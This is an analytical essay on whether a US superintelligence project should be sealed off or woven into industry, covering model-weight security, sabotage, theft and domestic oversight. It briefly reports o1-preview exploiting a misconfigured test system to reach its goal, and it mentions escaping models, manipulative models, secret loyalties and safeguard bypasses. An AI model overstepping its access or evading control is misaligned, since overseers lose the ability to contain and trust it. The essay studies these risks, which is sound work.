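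Secret sabotage can corrupt one training run without affecting a bank's computers in the same building. Hendrycks and colleagues think that bombing would probably be unnecessary, and that some computer attacks would leave few traces and cause little diplomatic trouble. But the attacker would need detailed access to the site's computers, and damage from a mistake could still spread to other customers. If the sabotage failed, the next step would be to attack cooling and power, which everyone in the building shares.

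Some researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and reassurance, along with resilience (the ability to withstand an attack). *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that the United States could survive a dangerous period without having to win the race or stop it.

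Making shared cloud infrastructure more resilient would protect civilians, but it would weaken deterrence by sabotage. A cloud company that keeps copies of a hospital's records at a second site can keep copies of a model's weights there too. Both the hospital and the superintelligence project would then recover sooner after an attack.

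## What separation and integration would each do to security and secrecy

A second copy of a model's weights protects a project against sabotage but gives thieves another place to steal them from. RAND (2024) therefore advised AI companies to keep their copies on a few closely monitored systems. An isolated national project could do this more easily than a company that runs its models in many data centres for customers.

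A thief who stole the weights would have a finished model, and stealing the methods would help the thief train better models later. A project would also want to protect its plans, because a saboteur who knew the date of a training run would know when to strike. A rival could use evidence of progress, such as test scores, to work out how long it has left to respond.

Foreign states would want all of this. Criminals would mostly want the weights, which they could use or sell. An insider, who would already have access to the building, might work for either or act alone out of anger or conviction.

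Training methods are harder to protect than model weights because they can be described with much less data. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the hardware limits data leaving the site to 10 kilobytes a second. Copying the weights out would take more than six years. A five-kilobyte description of a new training method, about 850 words, would take half a second, and an employee could also remember it.

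*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of methods could match a model with about a third of the computing it would otherwise need. The rival would still need chips, data and capable engineers.

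### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for the security of AI models comes from a 2024 RAND study. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. It then defined five security levels according to which attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
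| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Outside security reviews, rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

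In 2024 RAND judged that "achieving SL5", the highest of its five security levels, "is currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it consulted mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also considered limits on how fast data can leave a system extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective.

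Leading companies had made some progress by 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4, though it did not claim they would stop the most capable states. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who adapted the five levels to methods, wrote that most leading developers might already have the measures needed at the lower levels. They thought developers could probably start on the third level without much change to how they worked.

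The top levels, SL4 and SL5, were further away. An expert interviewed for *America's Superintelligence Project* estimated that SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a massive investment. On that estimate, a company that started when the report was published in April 2025 would have reached SL4 in October 2026 at the earliest. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an attempt to set detailed requirements for SL5, reached only its first revision in 2026. The leading companies were therefore probably still well short of SL5.

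### The case for a sealed site

*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI, makes the most detailed case for a sealed site. They spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and AI researchers.

Much of the evidence concerns suppliers. China makes many of the transformers, generators and other parts that American data centres need, and could tamper with them or delay deliveries. Another weak point is the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server and keeps working when the server is off. A Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of these chips, so a spy who compromised its products could reach servers worldwide.

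In November 2024 the Harrises toured an AI data centre with former special forces soldiers. One of them estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months, leaving the $2 billion facility idle. Simple additions to the building could block the cheapest version of the attack.

The AI companies seemed no better prepared. A former OpenAI researcher described one flaw that gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model and another that let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. Staff had reported both, but months passed without a fix. At one company, researchers joked that they worked for the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on everything they did.

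*America's Superintelligence Project* recommends building a new data centre far from any city. Several teams had tentatively concluded that upgrades could not make an existing one secure enough. For example, servers would have to be far from the outer walls, because computers give off faint electromagnetic signals that spies can read. Intelligence agencies would help design the building and its chips, and the United States or its allies would make the critical parts. Researchers would also move to secure sites, since spies can easily bug an office in San Francisco.

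The project would vet staff thoroughly and monitor them continuously. It would also spy on and disrupt rival projects from the start, because the security specialists the Harrises interviewed did not think defence alone could work.

This project would keep its sites and staff separate from the civilian AI economy, but not its funding or products. The Harrises expect private investors to pay for much of the work and to earn a return from any models it can sell safely. The government would pay for security, control of the AI and oversight, which investors have less reason to fund.

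### How far the interviews can carry it

Nearly all the people quoted are anonymous, and the published version redacts many details. It is reasonable to withhold instructions for wrecking a data centre, but readers can't check the $20,000 estimate as a result. Many of the interviewees had spent their careers attacking or defending secret sites, so they know what states are capable of but may be too quick to assume that states have already used those capabilities.

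The claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company has the weakest support. It relies largely on a former defence official's judgement and on how easy the theft looked. Known cases, such as that of a Google engineer who stole AI secrets for Chinese firms, show that spying happens but not that it has succeeded at every leading company.

Experts also contradicted one another on facts that were easier to check. Department of Energy officials said that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt at a single site within the next couple of years. People installing gas turbines put the limit at three to five gigawatts. The Harrises guessed that the officials had considered only low-carbon power.

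The interviews are good evidence that serious weaknesses existed in 2024 and early 2025, especially because RAND drew on a different set of interviews and reached similar conclusions about the most capable attackers. The interviews are weaker evidence of how common those weaknesses were, and they cannot show that a sealed site would work, since nobody has built one for AI on this scale. If RAND's more optimistic experts are right, good security at existing companies might be enough.

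### What sealing would cost

A sealed project would lose some of its best candidates. A senior researcher told the Harrises that well over half of the researchers at leading American AI companies were born abroad, and many are Chinese citizens. Vetting could exclude many of them, and constant surveillance would put off others. *America's Superintelligence Project* accepts this loss but predicts that many of the best will come anyway, because they see the work as a calling.

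Researchers who joined would work more slowly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation to protect methods, giving each person only the information their job requires. A researcher stuck on a problem might never learn that a colleague had solved it. At the fourth level, they add strict travel rules, a duty to report relationships and a ban on AI programming assistants that run outside the site.

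The Manhattan Project faced the same choice. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted strict compartmentalisation, but Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, held regular meetings where scientists discussed one another's work. The laboratory had fences, guards and mail censors, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked there, still gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Fuchs was a refugee from Germany, but a ban on such refugees would also have excluded Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical work.

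Whether slower work is worth it depends on the risk of theft. Suppose a project needs 24 months to finish and is 12 months ahead of its rival. If security reduces its speed by a fifth, it will need 30 months and its lead will fall to six. Suppose also that strict security leaves a 10 per cent chance of a theft that wipes out the lead. The expected lead is then 5.4 months. With looser security and no slowdown, the expected lead is longer than that unless the chance of theft is above 55 per cent. (These figures are invented, but the Harrises clearly believe that the real risk is higher than that.)

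Fewer outsiders would look for faults in a sealed project's model. The Amazon researchers who reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards could do so because they had access to the model. A sealed project could hire testers with security clearance, but it would have far fewer testers than a product used by thousands of businesses.

The site would also be a single target. Backup copies could preserve the weights if the site were attacked, but the researchers would have nowhere equally secure to continue. They could stop while a rival caught up, or move to an ordinary data centre where the weights would be easier to steal. Splitting the project between several sites from the start would reduce this risk, but intelligence specialists told the Harrises that spies could tap the cables connecting the sites.

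### Customers, suppliers and shared code

RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect its weights. A sealed project needs only three of them: training, research and internal use. A company with customers usually needs a fourth, service to the public over the internet, and sometimes a fifth, installation on another organisation's computers.

A model that serves the public is hard to secure because it has to stay online and answer strangers. An attacker can pose as a customer and send a prompt that makes the surrounding software run hostile code. Customers can also train a cheaper model on the answers, which copies some of the original's abilities without access to the weights.

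Limits on outgoing data also become less useful. A service that sends its customers a million words a second needs a limit of about six megabytes a second. If thieves could disguise the two terabytes of weights as ordinary answers, they could copy them at that rate in about four days.

Outside suppliers create more ways to breach an AI company's security. Anthropic runs its commercial models on machines owned by Google, Amazon and SpaceX, which all have competing AI businesses. Encryption and contracts reduce the risk, but Anthropic still depends on other companies' staff, buildings and hardware.

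A sealed project would avoid many of these risks, but it would still be exposed to flaws in widely used software. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, left a large share of the world's secure websites vulnerable. Attackers had reportedly used it for months before it became public in 2014. A Google engineer and a Finnish security company found it independently, and OpenSSL's developers released a fix that anyone could install. Many systems stayed vulnerable long afterwards because their owners did not install it.

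Integration therefore spreads flaws, but it also spreads knowledge of how to fix them. When a bank's security team finds a fault in a program that AI companies also use, the repair protects those companies too. A sealed project could import the repair after checking it. But RAND's fifth level calls for software written by the project itself or bought from an extremely reliable source. Attackers would know less about such software, but so would outsiders who might otherwise find its faults before attackers do.

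### Steal it or stop it

Katzke and Futerman argue that if a project keeps every spy out, rivals that expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage may attack before the project finishes, because they can't keep pace by stealing the research.

They consider three ways the United States could avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no race to win. The United States might hide how close it was to building superintelligence, which they think is unlikely to work. Or China might expect to win and so have no need to attack, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

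The danger of attack is easier to dispute than the danger of theft. Bombing an American data centre could lead to nuclear war, so a rival might decide to do nothing even if it expected to lose the race. Katzke and Futerman reply that the rival might expect a limited attack not to escalate, particularly if it used a cyberattack instead of missiles. Their argument shows only that good security could create a risk of attack.

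Partial secrecy does not let a state gain a decisive advantage without giving its rival a strong reason to attack. Suppose security is good enough to keep the rival six months behind. If a state needs a year alone with superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, the rival can catch up in time and has little reason to attack, but the project will not gain the advantage it was built for. If a state needs only three months, the project's lead is decisive and the rival has a strong reason to attack.

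A project could avoid attack if its rival underestimated its lead or how quickly it could use that lead. A government could hardly plan on such a mistake, and a rival that overestimated either one would attack needlessly. A short lead may still be useful even if it brings no military advantage. Six months, for example, would cover the three-month delay for safety tests that Aschenbrenner imagined.

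The project could also guard its weights and methods but let rivals see its progress. This would reassure them while superintelligence was far off. Once it was close, what they saw would also show them when to attack, unless the project had agreed to stop. If the project hid its progress, rivals could still see the site's power use and might assume superintelligence was close. Suddenly losing a good spy could alarm them too.

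*America's Superintelligence Project* proposes to delay rivals by disrupting their projects first. It admits that this could lead to escalation but argues that the present course could too. That may be right, but sabotaging a rival state's project would give that state one more reason to attack the American one.

The dilemma also applies to private companies. If their security is as poor as the Harrises believe, rivals can already copy much of their work and have less reason to attack the companies. Better security would still be worthwhile because it also keeps out criminals, but a government that improves it quickly should expect rival states to change their behaviour.

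### Which secrets security needs

Secrecy about weights and methods has the clearest benefit, since a thief can use them directly, but the two do not need equal protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a developer might protect its weights at the fourth level and its methods at the second if it thought spies were more likely to target the weights. That would spare researchers the worst restrictions. But this split would be a poor choice for a project whose main advantage was a new method, at least until others discovered the method too.

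Hiding the project's existence could prevent an attack until a foreign intelligence service found it, but would do little to stop theft after that. Everyone the Harrises asked agreed that a large American project would use too much energy to hide from rivals. A project on rented chips could stay hidden for longer, but its model weights would then sit in a commercial data centre, among other people's staff and equipment. They would be better protected at a sealed site, though such a site is easy to find.

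The safety record includes test results, accidents and cases in which a model disobeyed its operators. Most of it can be published without helping a thief. In 2024, for example, OpenAI asked its model o1-preview to retrieve text from another program as a test of its hacking skills. The program failed to start, so the model found a badly configured part of the test system and used it to start a new copy that printed the text. OpenAI published an account of the incident but kept its training methods secret.

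Some details need temporary secrecy. A description of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, so security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A project could follow the same rule. It would have more trouble with results that reveal its progress. If it reported that a model had broken out of a well-defended test system, rivals would also learn how capable the model was.

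A project could publish that kind of result late or leave out the scores, but hiding the whole record would make the project less secure. Other developers might be using the same safeguard without knowing it is faulty. Inside the project, managers under pressure to finish could ignore a warning more easily if nobody outside, including legislatures and courts, would ever hear of it.

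## Who could hold the project to account at home

Secrecy that protects a project from foreign spies also shuts out many of the people who could supervise it at home. Few of these people can both discover a danger and stop it. A journalist can reveal a dangerous experiment but cannot end it, and a legislature can cut off a project's money only if it knows where the money goes.

The table compares three arrangements, using American institutions as the example. In the last one, an integrated industry, companies decide what to build and the state only regulates them. Inspectors general are officials who investigate a government department from within it.

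| | Separate project | Directed companies | Integrated industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | A few members get secret briefings. It can cut off the money. | It learns what officials and companies tell it. It can pass laws, but there may be no budget to cut. | It can question executives in public and pass laws. |
| Courts | They see little, because few people can sue and the state can withhold secrets. They can stop illegal acts that reach them. | They learn a lot if a company sues. They can overturn an order, but an informal request is harder to challenge. | They learn from suits by customers, rivals and regulators. They can award damages or stop a practice. |
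| Inspectors general | They can read secret records, but can only recommend changes. | They can investigate the officials and the contracts, but can only recommend changes. | No role inside the companies. |
| Regulators | Usually none from outside the project. | They get safety reports, perhaps with secret parts removed. They can fine companies. | They get fuller reports and can fine companies. |
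| Shareholders | None. | They learn of large effects on the business. They can replace directors but cannot cancel a lawful order. | They see the accounts and can replace directors. |
| Staff | They know the most, but risk prison if they reveal secrets. They can object or resign. | They can warn regulators about anything that is not classified. They can resign. | They can warn regulators, resign or join a rival. |
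| Customers | None. | They notice faults and delays. They can change supplier. | They can test products and change supplier. |
| Press | It depends on leaks, often years later. | It has leaks, court papers and company statements. | It also has customers and outside researchers. |

A separate project has no shareholders or customers and usually no outside regulator, so the government would mostly supervise itself. The American government did this with its atomic programme for three decades.

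### The atomic programme

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and very few members of Congress knew what the money was for. The Army first paid from funds it already controlled. When it needed more in early 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told House leaders about the bomb, and he told Senate leaders a few months later. They agreed to hide the money in the military budget under headings such as "Expediting Production", and the other members voted for it without knowing its purpose. Harry Truman came close to finding out in 1943, when he was a senator investigating waste in war production, but Stimson persuaded him to leave the project alone. Truman got a full account in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

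The scientists knew far more but had little influence. In 1945 the Interim Committee, a small group that advised on the bomb and the future of atomic energy, consulted four physicists. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), they were not full members and nobody had to follow their advice. Many of their colleagues disagreed with them about using the bomb against Japan. Seventy signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard, which went through official channels and probably did not reach Truman before the bombing.

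After the war Congress rejected a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in controlling atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members, whom the president chose and the Senate confirmed. The federal government owned all the material that could fuel a bomb or a reactor, and nearly all the plants that made it. Companies could run those plants only as contractors. The Act also made almost all information about atomic weapons and atomic power secret unless the Commission released it, and anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

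Congress set up a Joint Committee of nine senators and nine representatives to supervise the Commission. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a stronger duty than most agencies had. The committee had its own expert staff and became one of the most powerful in the history of Congress.

The Joint Committee often used that power to push the programme forward, because well-informed legislators can want a weapon as much as the people building it. In October 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers unanimously opposed a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, lobbied Truman to go ahead, and Truman agreed in January 1950. The public learned of this secret debate largely because another member, Senator Edwin Johnson, mentioned the new bomb on television.

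Secrecy also hid harm from the people who suffered it. In December 1949 the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air during a secret test. People who lived downwind found out in 1986, when the government published thousands of pages of old records. A 1947 Atomic Energy Commission memorandum advised against releasing documents about human experiments because they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

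The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and own reactors under licence and gave them access to some of the secret information, but it left the Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating it. In 1956 the Commission let a group of companies start building a reactor called Fermi 1 near Detroit, although its safety advisers said too little was known to be sure the reactor would be safe there. It also tried to withhold their report. This time outsiders could respond. Members of the Joint Committee protested in public, the car workers' union and two other unions took the Commission to court, and in 1957 Congress ordered that such reports be published. The unions lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

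Nobody could have brought a case like that against a secret weapons plant. In 1974 Congress split the Commission and gave the regulation of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can refuse a licence or shut a reactor down. The weapons plants stayed outside its authority. They had no independent safety overseer until 1988, when Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy must respond to but can reject.

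The part of the atomic programme that opened to industry therefore got a regulator with real power 28 years after the first Act. The part that stayed secret got only an adviser, 42 years after the Act. An AI project would start from a better position because thousands of people outside the government already understand the technology and could tell Congress what to look for. Their advice would become less useful the longer the project worked in secret.

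### Where civilian law stops

European law treats a sealed project and a shared one differently. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as ministries.

Suppose a company sells a model to European hospitals, and a defence ministry adapts a copy to choose targets. The Act covers the hospitals' copy but not the ministry's. If the model is among the most powerful, the company must also assess serious risks from it and report serious incidents. European regulators would therefore learn a lot about the underlying model, but nothing about what the ministry had added. If the company had trained the same model only for the ministry, regulators would learn nothing about it.

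The word "exclusively" means that a project can become exempt from regulation by giving up its civilian customers. A government that sealed off a project for security reasons would get this exemption automatically. The boundary is less clear for systems used to find terrorists, since intelligence services and police may both use them. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice, and that the exception fits poorly with earlier European case law.

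In the United States, the main laws on frontier models come from three states. California's SB 53, included in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is already in force and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must publish and follow a safety framework, and must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Reporting on internal use matters for superintelligence because the most capable models may never go on sale.

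New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), requires summaries of internal risks every three months. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

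How far these laws would reach a federal project depends on its form:

- A government laboratory would almost certainly be out of reach. SB 53 applies to "a person" who trains a frontier model and does not say whether that includes the government. Even if it did, the US Constitution generally stops states from regulating federal operations without the consent of Congress.
- A contractor that trained models for the government would probably count as a person. But SB 53 gives way where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract, so a clause forbidding the contractor to tell state officials about the work could be enough to silence it.
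- A company under informal direction would still have to comply. It could remove passages from published documents on grounds of national security, but it would have to describe what it had removed and why, as far as secrecy allowed, and keep the full version for five years.

All three state laws also exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. This excludes a kind of risk but does not exempt any developer. If the US Army lawfully used a company's model in an attack that killed 60 people, the deaths would not count, but they would if the model had escaped the company's control and killed the same number.

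Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based. A sealed project in Nevada would have no such users, so the laws might not cover it.

Even where the laws apply, they do more to inform regulators than to help them stop anything. The highest fine in California is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. The public learns less than regulators because the incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. California's AI law protects employees who work on safety and report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but it does not give them the same protection for going to a newspaper.

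State regulators may get stronger powers or lose the ones they have. New York's financial regulator can write further rules under the RAISE Act. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the New York and California laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

### A secret inside a secret

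Even if Congress got full access to a government project, its members would still have to understand what they saw. The law professor Ashley Deeks argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that AI adds a new difficulty to supervising national security work. She calls the problem a double black box because outsiders cannot see secret decisions, and now the officials who make those decisions may not understand how an AI system reached its advice.

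The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an extract from Deeks's 2025 book, argues that a government lawyer checking whether an operation is legal cannot question an algorithm about the evidence as they could a human analyst. The lawyer may also be unable to find out whether a contractor trained the algorithm on illegally obtained data. Power then moves from lawyers to the engineers who decide what the system should optimise. When something goes wrong, Deeks sees a "double unaccountability", because secrecy makes it hard to find out which agency was responsible and the technology makes it hard to tell whether the fault lay with the data, the developer or the user.

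Even before modern AI, the office that oversees US intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and gave a false description of them to the court that supervises them. Deeks expects such mistakes to become common as the tools become harder to understand. Contractors are also harder to oversee because the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, does not apply to them.

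She proposes a law on high-risk AI modelled on the covert action law, which requires the president to approve each secret operation and tell the intelligence committees. She would also have Congress create a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a permanent expert staff. Experience with the old atomic committee suggests that this would help Congress understand a project, though the hydrogen bomb gives reason to worry about how members might use that understanding.

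In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, doubts that the covert action model fits, since it assumes separate, identifiable actions. An AI system that helps run a battlefield produces outputs continuously, so Congress would have to decide which ones it wanted to hear about.

This objection is weaker for a superintelligence project than for the battlefield systems Patel had in mind. Building a model involves a few large decisions, such as starting a training run, connecting the finished model to other systems and letting it do research without a person checking each step. A law could require officials to report each decision. Timing is a harder problem, because oversight by Congress and the courts is reactive, according to Carnegie Mellon University's report on a lecture Deeks gave in March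 2026. An inquiry two years after a bad drone strike may prevent the next one, but an inquiry would be of little use after people had lost control of a superintelligence.

Deeks hopes that technology companies, allies and state governments can act as further checks, because the federal government needs their help. Patel replied in July 2025 that AI companies were unlikely to resist, since they were urging the government to use more AI. Anthropic did resist in 2026, but the Defense Department quickly turned to OpenAI. A company's refusal is a much stronger check when no competitor can replace the company. If the project were separate, the federal government would have its own model and would not need to ask a company for one.

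### Who would control the people in control?

A project could follow every rule and still leave a few people with enormous power. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence that could defeat any foreign army would also give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone at home. Control might rest with a company, the head of a project or a part of the security services. A coup would become far more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on the goodwill of the people in charge.

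An ordinary coup needs thousands of soldiers, many of whom may refuse. An AI system would not refuse unless its developers had built it to. Katzke and Futerman therefore want a superintelligence to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' orders. Working out those principles takes time and public debate, and a race allows little of either. A government that races to defend democracy would make one of the most important decisions in its history quickly and in secret.

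Forethought tentatively argues against a single Western project because of a similar worry. A single project would have no competitors with the skill and motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can follow one project more closely than five. Someone inside it could more easily give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the public while working for one person.

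Forethought considered ways to limit a single project's power. For example, the project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt them and compete to sell them. But a state monopoly would share its models only because of a policy, which it could change once it was powerful enough, whereas companies in a competitive market sell theirs because they need the money. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* similarly argues that a project that wins the race might give power back to others, but only by choice.

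Supporters of a single project can reply that it would be easier to supervise, because inspectors would have one site to visit and one set of records to read. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single project could set one limit at which everybody has to stop. Competing companies find this hard. By her account, Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was overtaking it.

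Whether a single project or several rival companies would be easier to supervise depends partly on who commits the abuse. Suppose staff hide dangerous test results. Inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of discovering this at a single project. With several companies to watch, they have only a 50 per cent chance at each, but rival companies have a separate 40 per cent chance of noticing. The total chance of discovery is then 70 per cent, slightly lower than for the single project. Now suppose the president orders the abuse and the inspectors work for the president. If their chance of exposing it falls to 10 per cent under both arrangements, the total chance is 10 per cent for the single project and 46 per cent with several companies, because rivals could still expose it.

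These figures are invented, and real companies might keep quiet to protect their contracts. But they show how the two sides may be addressing different dangers. A single project is easier for a government to control, which helps if the danger comes from careless developers but hurts if it comes from the government.

AI companies already concentrate power too. Gibbons compares the US president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone's agreement, with the heads of AI companies, who can decide to release a model that other people may use to harm millions. Forethought accepts that power may become very concentrated even with several projects, and thinks that having one project or several matters less than whether the arrangement is a good version of its kind.

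### Building safeguards into a project

Hastings-Woodhouse draws partly on interviews with experts to propose seven safety features that a good version of a single project might have. She takes no position on whether the government should start one.

Her most practical proposals concern reporting bad news. Technical teams would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after every large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence that the United States set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

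Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by contacting one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. More senior people would have to approve a longer pause, and a board would make the final decision. She compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker who sees a problem can stop the production line.

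False alarms would delay the project very little. If each of 300 researchers raised one every ten years, the project would have 30 a year. If each alarm took up an hour, the project would lose little more than a day a year. Spies inside the project could raise alarms just to delay it, but only briefly, because a longer delay would need a senior person's agreement.

The board would have to approve a new model before training, after the main training stage, before anyone used it inside the project and before it got access to more systems or data. Each time, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

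Unlike the Interim Committee's physicists or the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, this board would have the power to say no, granted by an act of Congress. She suggests choosing its members much like those of the nuclear safety board, which has up to five members, no more than three from the same party. The riskiest decisions would need a supermajority. If that meant four votes out of five, the president's party could not approve a dangerous step alone.

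The board would still depend on a president who respected its independence. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. A federal judge later found that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the eight who had sued. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse uses as another template for the board. A president who wanted an AI model trained could dismiss board members who objected and let the courts decide months later whether that was legal.

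Finding qualified members would also be difficult. Most people who understand the largest models work for the companies and might already have joined the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would instead recruit from independent safety organisations and government testing bodies. She would also add a special inspector general with technical expertise, like the one who monitored spending on the reconstruction of Afghanistan, and a separate team whose only job would be to estimate the risk of catastrophe.

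Her system would deal much better with an accident than with a power grab. She says concentrated power is outside her subject, although she would have one division prepare a plan for an attempted takeover from inside. Most of the reports would go to the project's leaders, its auditors and senior officials. If those people were misusing the project, they would be the ones receiving the warnings. Inspectors general report to Congress, and those reports from the Defense Department become public within 60 days with the secrets removed, but a researcher who discovered a secret loyalty could not wait for the next one. She would give staff better legal protection when they disagreed, including a representative who could argue their case anonymously. This protection would be much more useful if the representative could go directly to a congressional committee.

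### Requests that nobody has to defend

Under state direction, companies keep their shareholders, customers and duties under state law, while elected officials have some say over what they build. This seems to combine the advantages of the other two arrangements, but it can also weaken both sets of controls. If a minister asks a company for something and the company agrees, the legislature may have no budget to examine and the courts may have no order to overturn. Both sides can then deflect criticism, the company by saying the government wanted it and the government by saying the company volunteered.

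The American interventions of 2026 show that formal orders are easier to challenge than requests. Anthropic could sue over its supply chain label, and two courts had to explain their rulings in public. Nobody sued over the request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. The customers who had to wait would probably have lost if they had sued. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a case about official pressure on social media companies because the users and states that brought it could not show that the pressure had harmed them.

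Shareholders may not learn much either. Anthropic published its spending commitments because it wanted to sell shares, and a company has to tell investors about an order that badly damages its business. A company has less reason to mention a request that barely affects its business, such as giving an intelligence agency early access to a model. US securities law also lets the head of a federal agency, with the president's authority, excuse a company that is helping with a national security matter from some accounting rules.

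Some checks on government direction remain. Staff can still talk to regulators about unclassified work, rivals may complain about favouritism, and a company can refuse and force the government to issue an order. Each of these depends on someone deciding that opposing the government is worth the consequences, and after Anthropic's experience few companies may think it is.

Congress could make it harder to keep such requests quiet by requiring officials to put each one in writing and send a copy to a committee. Deeks points to existing models, including the report a president must send Congress within 48 hours of sending troops into combat. The copies could stay secret for a time, as long as the company was free to take its own copy to court.
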